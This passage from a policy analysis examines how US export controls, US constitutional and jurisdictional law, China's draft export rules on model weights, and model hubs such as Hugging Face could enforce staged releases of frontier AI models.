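The other pending bills will lapse in January along with the American AI Security Act, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. AIP's science-policy bill tracker, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed no cosponsors for S.5061 in August, and King & Spalding had already judged the bill unlikely to pass this session in its current form.

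Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They also report that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier-model safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

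The president can veto any bill Congress passes, and in September Trump dismissed calls from AI executives for a slowdown. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### How the January 2025 rule reached models trained abroad

Export controls already reach much further than any of these bills. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, added a control number, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that it covered those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations on advanced chips already subject to American export controls. Sending such weights almost anywhere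 outside a short list of allied countries would require a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

The rule reached foreign models through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain items made abroad with American technology. As BIS applied it, if a company in country B built a data centre around controlled chips and trained a large enough model there, the weights counted as a product of those chips and came under American law. This applied even if the company, its staff and the data centre were all foreign. In Simpson Thacher's example, a Chinese company would need an American licence to pass its own model to another Chinese company inside China.

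This would have closed the route RSA took through its Australian affiliate. An AI affiliate could hire foreign staff and write its own code, but most advanced chips would still have tied it to the United States.

However, the rule did not cover published weights, because American export regulations generally do not apply to information and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. A licence controls who receives an item, and a public download has no particular recipient to approve. An American company therefore needed a licence to send unpublished weights to a partner or its own affiliate in most foreign countries, but it could upload the same file to a public hub from California without one.

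This is backwards for a staging mandate, because the widest release most needs a delay. Congress or BIS could reuse the link to chips and drop the exclusion, so that nobody could publish weights trained on controlled chips before a set date. That rule would have the broadest territorial reach of any of these proposals. It would still miss models trained on chips outside American control, and perhaps many others. The hypothetical laboratory's model in the European example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been well below the threshold.

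In May 2025 the government announced a rescission of this rule and told officials not to enforce it, but did not formally rescind it. According to the National Law Review, the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, and Commerce could start enforcing it again without a new rulemaking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. By the end of September, Commerce planned to issue a replacement that would formally rescind the old rule. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on a narrower problem, Chinese developers' use of restricted chips rented through overseas data centres.

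Commerce has also tried attaching conditions to chip sales. In January 2026 it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. Commerce could similarly require buyers to promise to stage their releases, which would give Washington some influence over models released abroad. But this would work only if buyers wanted the chips, and none of the H200s approved for Chinese customers had shipped by May. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

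### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a particular transaction needs a licence. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users, so it responded by switching both models off for everyone. BIS had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, and the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's financial filing.

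Mills reports that the trigger was a method for bypassing the models' safeguards, which might have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The licence requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country.

Commerce never published the letter, so its legal basis is known only from reports. The National Law Review says the letter reportedly invoked the Export Control Reform Act, which is the main export-control statute, and rules on military-intelligence uses. Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and got answers back without receiving the model's weights, so in practice Commerce was treating access to a model as an export.

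The restrictions lasted less than three weeks for most users. On 26 June Commerce let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Mills says Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards. In July the National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic was by then restricting Mythos by choice, since Mills says the company was widening access gradually through its Glasswing programme.

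The episode is strong evidence that American law can reach closed models released abroad. The Commerce Department needed no new law, published rule, court order or help from another government. It could use the same power to enforce the early stages of a staging mandate, including for foreign customers.

The case gives no similar evidence about open weights, because Commerce never had to argue that a public download is an export despite the exclusion for published software. Anthropic is also a domestic company, and it obeyed the letter, so no court ruled on whether Commerce had the authority to send it. A Chinese developer with its staff and servers in China might have ignored the letter.

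If Washington enforced staging this way often, it could also weaken staging by increasing demand for models supplied from outside American jurisdiction. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that an American ability to "turn off the switch" would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models. Customers abroad who share that worry have a reason to choose weights they can download and keep.

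### When an American statute applies abroad

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The Supreme Court restated this rule for interpreting statutes in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case.

S.5061 may not be clear enough to reach a release abroad. It refers to "interstate or foreign commerce", but the Supreme Court has refused to treat general references to foreign commerce as enough. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), the Court held that an employment discrimination statute did not protect an American working for an American company in Saudi Arabia, even though the statute defined commerce to include trade between a state and any place outside it. Within months, Congress extended the statute to American citizens working abroad for American employers or for foreign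 companies that American employers control.

A staging statute could copy that amendment almost directly. This would give the statute a control test and settle how it applies to affiliates, which S.5061 leaves open to dispute.

The government could also try to show that a foreign release is partly domestic. Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court asks what conduct the statute focuses on and whether that conduct took place in the United States. If S.5061 focuses on a model's entry into American commerce, downloads by Americans might be enough for the law to apply. If it focuses on the upload, an affiliate that uploads from B to a hub in C has a good defence. A careful drafter would specify the focus in the statute rather than leave it to a judge.

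### Bringing a foreign developer to court

An American court can enforce even a clearly worded statute only against a defendant it has power over. That power is easy to establish over an American parent company. For a foreign one, courts usually ask whether it deliberately did business in the country and whether the claim arises from that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear a claim against an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor but had not specifically targeted New Jersey.

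A laboratory that posts model weights for free on a public hub could make a similar argument, particularly if it has no American customers and treats visitors from every country alike. Selling API access to Americans would weaken that argument, and signing a contract with an American hub might too.

Congress has more power than the states to bring foreign developers into court. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a terrorism law that gave federal courts jurisdiction over foreign defendants based on specified conduct, holding that the constitutional limits on federal courts differ from those on state courts. Congress might therefore be able to give federal courts jurisdiction over developers that offer a covered model to Americans, but it is uncertain how far the ruling extends beyond terrorism.

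Winning such a case might still achieve little. A court can enter judgment against a developer that never appears, but if the developer has no American revenue, the daily penalty in S.5061 could grow for years without being collected.

### Publishing weights as free speech

American developers can challenge their own government's rules on constitutional grounds that are seldom available against foreign governments' rules. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. In the 1990s, First Amendment challenges to American controls on encryption were fairly successful.

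As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants lacked firm deadlines and proper access to a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

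Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that code performs tasks as well as expressing ideas, and that national security could justify restricting it. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export controls were lawful.

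A developer that wants to publish weights would rely on both cases to argue that weights carry knowledge researchers study and build on, and that a mandatory wait is a prior restraint. The government would answer that people wrote Bernstein's code and other people could read it, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, which almost everyone uses only to run the model. The *Bernstein* panel limited its reasoning to source code and left open the status of code that only machines read. On the government's view, a staging rule regulates what a file can do, regardless of any ideas it contains.

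The government's reply seems stronger for weights than it was for encryption, although researchers examine weights directly to learn how models work. No appeals court appears to have decided the question. A court could well give weights some protection and then apply the test for rules that limit speech only incidentally. Under that test, the government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than that interest requires.

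A mandate's design would matter under that test. A fixed wait leaves officials no discretion, and S.5061 would let a developer publish after 21 days regardless of the NSA's view. An evidence test looks more like the licensing system that the *Bernstein* panel rejected, so it would need deadlines and quick access to a court. The American AI Security Act partly meets the first need by allowing deployment when the government misses its deadline, and the Senate negotiators' plan would let companies sue. A long wait would also be hard to defend if a comparable foreign model were already downloadable, because the government would struggle to show that the delay protected anyone.

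Foreign developers have a weaker First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when they are closely tied to American ones. An affiliate in B therefore could not rely on the amendment for its upload, though its American parent might. Americans who want to download the weights could also bring their own claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, because the requirement burdened their right to receive it.

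## China's draft export controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules that would let them control the export of model weights. The Chinese government has a great deal of power over Chinese laboratories because their staff, offices and bank accounts are in China, while American and European regulators have little power over those that earn nothing in their markets.

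Announcement No. 48 from China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The additions are still a draft, but since the day they published it, the ministries have required exporters to register any export of those technologies in advance. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the registration requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

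China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies dates from 2001. Exporters may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and must register the contract for anything else, according to the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2025). The July 2025 revision dealt with battery materials and traditional Chinese building methods. Beijing had already used the catalogue in a dispute over software in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

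No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. On 17 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state-media commentary, noted that the consultation had ended but still described the additions as proposals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm article posted on 3 December, also treats the catalogue as a draft. A Chinese developer therefore doesn't yet need one of the proposed licences but may already have to register.

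ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with such a registration duty, and thinks Beijing added this one because it wants better data before deciding what to license. The ministry gives much the same reason.

### Three thresholds

The entry that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training and inference. It applies to any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten.

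No Chinese model released by 20 October met the compute test, according to ChinaTalk. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models already meet the parameter test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had no models above two trillion parameters, but all had models near or above one trillion and could cross the threshold with their next releases.

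The two tests give such different results because many Chinese laboratories use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model works on any one piece of text. A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active ones. If Alibaba had trained it on 35 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, C would be about 2 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold. A model of the same size that used all its parameters at once would need about 5 × 10²⁶ for the same data. The parameter test counts all 2.4 trillion either way.

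But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and ChinaTalk points out that laboratories could design models to stay below the threshold. A team planning a model with 2.4 trillion parameters could use fewer experts and reduce the total to 1.95 trillion, keeping the number of active parameters the same. The model would lose some capability, but perhaps not much. This would be harder for Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. It could still publish a smaller version of such a model and keep the full version on its servers.

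The draft can still cover a model below both numerical thresholds because of its ranking. Akin reads the draft as referring to the model's ranking at the time of export. The ranking may come from any mainstream testing organisation or large industrial platform, Chinese or foreign, and may concern overall performance, a specialised skill, global usage, safety or training efficiency. With so many eligible rankings, a fairly small model could reach the top ten in one of them. Chinese open-weight models fill most of the top ten on the marketplace OpenRouter, so usage alone might bring several of them under the rule if officials accept OpenRouter's figures.

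China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview probably meets none of the three tests. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reports that the model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and was trained by China Telecom on 8,192 Huawei chips. By the same approximation, it would have needed almost a quadrillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. It could qualify only by ranking high on some narrow list.

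Read literally, the ranking test could also favour developers that skip the earlier stages of a staged release. Outsiders can rank a model only once they can use it, so a model first released as weights has no public ranking on the day of export. If the laboratory opens an API first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the model may already be in a top ten by the time the weights are ready. Officials could avoid this by accepting the developer's own benchmark results.

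A model's training data can also bring it under the draft. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and offered as a service would be on the prohibited list, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence. The Straits Times presents important data as an extra condition of the two-trillion test, but Akin and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) both treat it as a separate control. Developers would be safer following the law firms' reading. The draft exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it meets some safety conditions, but according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal this doesn't exempt a model that crosses one of the other thresholds.

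### Publishing weights for the first time

Some summaries of the draft say that open-source technology is exempt, while others say it needs a licence. Both are right, because the draft treats technology that is already public differently from the act of open-sourcing it. The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (IT之家, 2026) reproduces in full the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, in which the ministry lists open-sourcing among the exports that would receive an automatic licence. Global Times translates this as "immediate approval upon filing".

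The draft therefore does not cover Kimi K3, because Moonshot published its weights in July. It would cover a successor with three trillion parameters until Moonshot released it. The first upload would be an export of restricted technology and would need a licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically. The controls would not apply to later copying and hosting of the public weights. A laboratory could hardly skip the filing and then claim that its own upload had made the model public, since the upload is the export that needs the licence.

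Until the final catalogue takes effect, the laboratory has to decide whether to register. The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether a technology is on the list. Registration applies when someone in China licenses technology for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. An open licence licenses the weights to everyone at once. The registration form asks for the recipient, which is hard to name for a public download, but it also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing.

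Early practice supports that reading. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October post by a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster. The post claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. If so, registration took less than a week. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of a ranking or another entry on the list, or just to be safe. There seems to be no independent confirmation of the post.

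Akin describes the automatic licence as available for restricted technologies, but some AI technologies would be prohibited outright. One of these is AI that generates malicious code and rewrites it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear when a general model that can write good malware would count, so a laboratory that can't tell whether its model does has a reason to remove the ability before publishing. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than prohibited.

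If officials refused to treat a release as automatic, the developer would have to follow the ordinary procedure, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as having two steps. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent before beginning serious negotiations, and local officials have 30 working days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which can take up to 15 more working days. Together the two steps can take nine weeks, about as long as the longest review in the proposed American AI Security Act. The procedure is also written for exports with a foreign buyer and a contract, and an open release has neither.

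Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was still unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A developer would want to know whether officials can delay a filing, whether each retrained version needs a new filing, and whose rankings count. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the automatic licences as an exemption already in force, because the final text could change them.

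### Four ways to serve users abroad

The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology leaves China, so the same model can face different rules depending on how foreigners use it. The table applies to models that meet one of the thresholds and are not on the prohibited list.

| How foreigners get the model | Registration duty in force now | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app run from China | Apparently none | Outside the controls |
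| Weights licensed to a foreign customer | Register before export | Ordinary licence |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Unclear | Licence, which can be automatic |
| First open release of the weights | Probably register | Licence, granted automatically |

The ministry doesn't count an API service as an export, because customers never receive the weights. But if a developer runs its API from a data centre in Singapore, it has to send the weights there first, and the ministry treats that deployment as an export even when the developer owns the data centre. The ministry would also exclude lightweight versions of models that run on a user's own device, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that officials haven't defined these in detail.

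Licensing weights privately to one foreign customer would be harder than publishing them for everyone. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, and Colville expects the new requirements to delay or prevent such partnerships. Yet Z.ai could publish the same weights under an automatic licence, and the cloud company could then use them without an export licence. American export rules have a similar gap for published weights. Neither country designed its controls specifically to slow open release.

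### When the owner becomes foreign

An exporter must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, when it licenses technology in China for use abroad, or when the owner or actual controller of such technology becomes a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

The change-of-control trigger does the most to keep a company that relocates subject to the draft rules. Suppose a Chinese laboratory sets up a parent company in Singapore, keeps its researchers and models in China, and later sells the parent to an American buyer. Setting up the parent may already require registration, because the technology now has a foreign owner. If the laboratory instead assigns the models to the Singapore company, that is a transfer of ownership. The later sale would require another registration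 if the technology was still in China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the trigger might also cover a sale to a foreign-owned company inside China, even if the technology never leaves the country.

For now, registration gives Beijing information but no formal veto. Once the catalogue is final, such a deal would need a licence if it involved a restricted technology. Beijing would then no longer have to rely on investment review, which it used in the Manus case.

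ChinaTalk's view that a company can't escape by moving may be too strong for one that leaves China completely, because the triggers refer to technology in China. If a developer had moved its team and models before October and then trained a new model from scratch in Singapore, no trigger would clearly apply to the new model. The meaning of control is also unsettled. A law firm's guide, National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), lists actual control and minority investments among the open questions. An investor with 30% of the shares and a veto over major decisions might or might not count as having control.

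Country A could borrow the duty to report a change of control for its own mandate. Its regulator would then learn that a covered developer was leaving while the models were still within the country's jurisdiction.

### A gate without stages

China's draft would limit only transfers of model weights out of the country, whereas a staging mandate limits how quickly the public gets access to a model, both at home and abroad. The draft would set no order of release or waiting period, and it would not require developers to show that defenders had used an earlier stage to prepare. A laboratory could give its weights to every company in China on the first day without exporting anything, although posting them on a download page that foreigners can open would probably count as an export.

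The aims are different too. In its answers to reporters, the commerce ministry stressed security, warning that malicious-code technology could reach non-state groups and saying that AI must stay under human control. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the controls also aim to prevent an outflow of core technology. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from Hong Kong's HK01, describes the list mainly as a way to protect national assets by stopping foreigners from carrying off whole technology platforms.

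The draft controls on large models seem aimed more at protecting technology than at preventing misuse. The thresholds measure size, computing power and rank, none of which shows whether a model can help an attacker. ChinaTalk also lists this entry among those that seem primarily concerned with intellectual property, though it notes that Xi Jinping treats intellectual property as part of national security. The ministry plans to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, which makes sense if the aim is to protect a technological lead.

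Even so, the draft would give Beijing notice before the weights are public, as S.5061 would give the American government. Unlike S.5061, it would also include the power to refuse a licence. A Chinese laboratory would have to file before its first upload, and Beijing could then ask questions, demand changes or stop treating the licence as automatic. It would not depend on a hub's cooperation or a foreign court. Country A's wait for a comparable Chinese model would lengthen only if Beijing chose to use these powers, which it would do for its own reasons.

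### The end of Chinese open weights, or a reserve power

The draft followed months of talks. In July Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that officials were also consulting chip companies. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is closer to the lenient end of that range.

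People who expect Chinese open weights to become scarce can point to what the companies have done since the Reuters story. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published when the story appeared, Stanford China scholar Graham Webster suggested watching for closed releases from laboratories that used to publish their best models, and for open models with limits that the government had required. In November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

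The link between these events and the government is weaker than the timing suggests, although they look like Webster's signs. Alibaba had already kept its top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. The companies may have cut their models' hacking skills because they feared the proposed ban or because they worried about misuse. According to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist had also said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which had weaker hacking skills, was still available to download by early December.

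Another interpretation is that Beijing wants the power to stop releases but does not plan to use it widely. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them. Webster pointed out in July that the government already had the regulatory power to limit open releases and had not used it. China also benefits from openness, which has won its laboratories users and trust around the world. Offering an automatic licence for open-sourcing also suggests that officials do not want to end the practice.

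Releases continued after the announcement, but they are weaker evidence for this view than they appear. Xing4.1-Preview, which is on Hugging Face, is probably too small to need a licence. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion for public technology also gives laboratories a reason to release their largest models before the rule is final. A large number of releases in the autumn could therefore mean that developers feel safe, or that they expect publishing to become harder.

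The reserve-power reading fits the evidence better so far, because there is no public report of Beijing refusing or delaying an open release under the new rules. A harder test will come when a laboratory files to publish a model that is above the thresholds and unusually good at hacking. The ministry's promise of automatic approval is an administrative convenience, so it could withdraw the promise for one model without a new law, and outsiders might see only a late release.

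## Enforcing a stage at model hubs and cloud hosts

China can stop its own laboratories before they upload a model, but country A cannot do the same to a developer abroad. It would have to act through the hubs that distribute the weights and the cloud companies that run them. No country appears to make either of them enforce a release schedule, so A's orders would be new, although hubs already use many of the tools they would need to comply.

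Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied how hubs police what users upload. They read the policies, terms of service and public discussion pages of Hugging Face, the software-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image models. Most of their cases involve hateful, sexual or copyrighted material, where a moderator has to judge what a model contains or what people might do with it. A hub enforcing a staging rule would have the easier task of determining whether the developer may publish a file yet.

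### Before the weights are public

Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face. Country A could order the hub to hold an upload until the developer supplied a release certificate from A's regulator. The certificate would name the developer, give the earliest publication date and include a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file. The hub would compute the code itself, check that it matched the certificate and open the page once the date arrived. A hub can act most usefully at this stage because the public doesn't yet have a copy.

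Hugging Face hosts too many models for anyone to review them all by hand. It held over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, by Gorwa and Veale's count, and at least 3 million models by September 2026, according to company figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. But hubs record the size of every file, so A could require certificates only for large ones. An upload like Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would be hard to miss.

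The hub can't tell from file size who trained a model or how capable it is. A developer could also present a new model as a modified version of an old one, but this would mean lying to the hub. That would at least give A a clear offence to prosecute if the developer had any presence there.

The model card is the page that documents a model on the hub. Country A could make some of its fields compulsory, such as the developer's name, the model it derives from and the certificate number, but the uploader fills in the card. Civitai promised human review of new images from models that depict real people or children, but apparently only if the uploader had labelled the model that way. Gorwa and Veale doubt that anyone making illegal images would volunteer the label, and a developer breaking a staging rule would have as little reason to be honest. A hub could still catch careless uploaders by searching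 the cards for the names of models under a hold.

Hubs can also restrict who downloads a model. Hugging Face lets uploaders require users to accept a licence and share their contact details. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Hugging Face gave access only to people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. A staging mandate could use a check like this while only vetted researchers have access to the weights.

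Gorwa and Veale point out that hubs don't verify the contact details, so such a gate may be little more than "friction theatre". Proper identity checks would fix that, and A would then know who received each copy from the hub. But the gate can't control what those people do with their copies. Hugging Face faced this problem in June 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a hateful message board. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with stronger warnings and no demo. The staff couldn't find a gate or licence that would confine it to research, and they eventually blocked access completely.

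### Downloads, copies and takedowns

Once the download page is open, country A could order the hub to block visitors from A. That would stop most ordinary users and any company that wanted to obey the law, but not someone who got the file from a person in another country, or attackers outside A.

A hub can also leave a model up but make it harder to use, for example by switching off the demo, hiding the page from search results or disabling the button that sends the model to a cloud service. These steps mainly affect people with little technical skill. The hub's download records may be more useful to A, because they could show how many copies were downloaded before an order arrived.

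Copies of a popular model soon diverge because users fine-tune it, compress it to run on smaller machines, or merge it with others, and then upload the results. A hub can find exact copies by their fingerprints, as social media companies do with known illegal images, but any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. The hub could instead compare weights, because a lightly retrained model usually has weights numerically close to the original's. That would take far more computing, and someone would have to judge doubtful cases. Gorwa and Veale found little evidence that hubs can easily automate a serious analysis of models.

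A site can still host versions of a program years after banning it, without anyone needing to move to a less cooperative site. In 2019, the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after an outcry. Other people reconstructed it, and GitHub quickly removed their versions. But in autumn 2023, several copycats still appeared to be available on GitHub, even though its policies seemed to prohibit them.

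People may copy models they expect a hub to remove. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading every celebrity model he had liked, in case the site deleted them. In April 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, a storage feature that lets users keep a model after the site removes it. Country A would therefore do better to send its order to the hub before announcing it.

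### What removal achieved for LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Meta announced its first LLaMA large language model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta responded with takedown requests, including a copyright notice sent to GitHub later that month against a program that downloaded the leaked weights.

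The requests made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites, but they didn't stop the torrent. Meta's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research, probably did more to restrain companies. Some academics respected it too. Vicuna's developers, who built their chatbot on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so that users would still need to get the originals from Meta. Meta kept some influence over people who cared about its permission, but it could no longer control who else got the model. It offered LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to the public that July.

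The release of WizardLM-2 was closer to a breach of a staging rule. Microsoft researchers published the model on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had missed the toxicity testing that the company's release process required. By then people had downloaded the two available versions. They re-uploaded copies to Hugging Face, and commercial hosts later offered the larger version. Microsoft had used the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute a model, so it had no obvious copyright claim against the uploaders or the hosts.

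The researchers had also announced a third version, with 70 billion parameters, but had not yet uploaded it, and it does not seem to have come out since. Microsoft was therefore able to withhold the version still on its own machines, but its change of mind had very little effect on the two it had already published.

Both companies wanted their weights back, but a developer that deliberately publishes on day 10 won't send anyone a copyright notice. A would therefore need its own power to order removal, whatever the licence allows. The order would also have to cover copies uploaded by other people, many of whom would have broken no law when they downloaded the model.

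### Which law reaches which hub

Hugging Face is an American company, and Gorwa and Veale list it under both American and French jurisdiction. An American order could cover its site worldwide, because the company controls its pages wherever the visitor is. American law protects hosts from liability for most of what their users upload, so Congress would have to impose any staging duty expressly.

Other governments sometimes get worldwide removals as well. In August 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing a ban on political use in the licence of some underlying software. The company said the rightsholder had made the request, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure was behind it. In 2021 GitHub had received similar requests citing Chinese law. Much of the material could still be reached from Europe, which suggests that GitHub refused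 to remove it worldwide.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosts that serve users in the EU, wherever the company is based. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it loses this protection if it finds out and fails to act quickly. It must give people a way to report illegal content, explain removals to the uploader, and tell the authorities what it has done about their orders. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or a valid national law, so a model released early could count as illegal content if the EU or a member state had a staging rule.

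Gorwa and Veale doubt that a complaint would give a hub the required knowledge if the hub needed scientific analysis to check the complaint. A claim that a model could help someone build a weapon would raise this difficulty. A regulator's notice that a named file has no certificate would be much easier to verify.

The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. A requirement to scan every upload for signs of an unreleased model would probably violate that ban. Asking for a certificate with each large upload seems legally safer, since the Act already makes online marketplaces collect identity details from traders before letting them sell. The territorial reach of a removal order may go no further than its purpose strictly requires, so a European authority would have to justify removing a file for users in Brazil as well as in Belgium.

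The Digital Services Act places stricter duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including regular assessments of the risks they create. Hugging Face probably falls below that threshold, since UA.News reports just over 18 million users worldwide. Authorities can also order takedowns under EU product-safety law and recalls under the AI Act. But Gorwa and Veale find that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act really took account of model hubs, which affect the public through a fairly small number of developers.

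Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain employees, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Shivam wrote in *AI in 2026* in early December that the purchase still needed regulatory approval and was expected to close in the first half of 2027.

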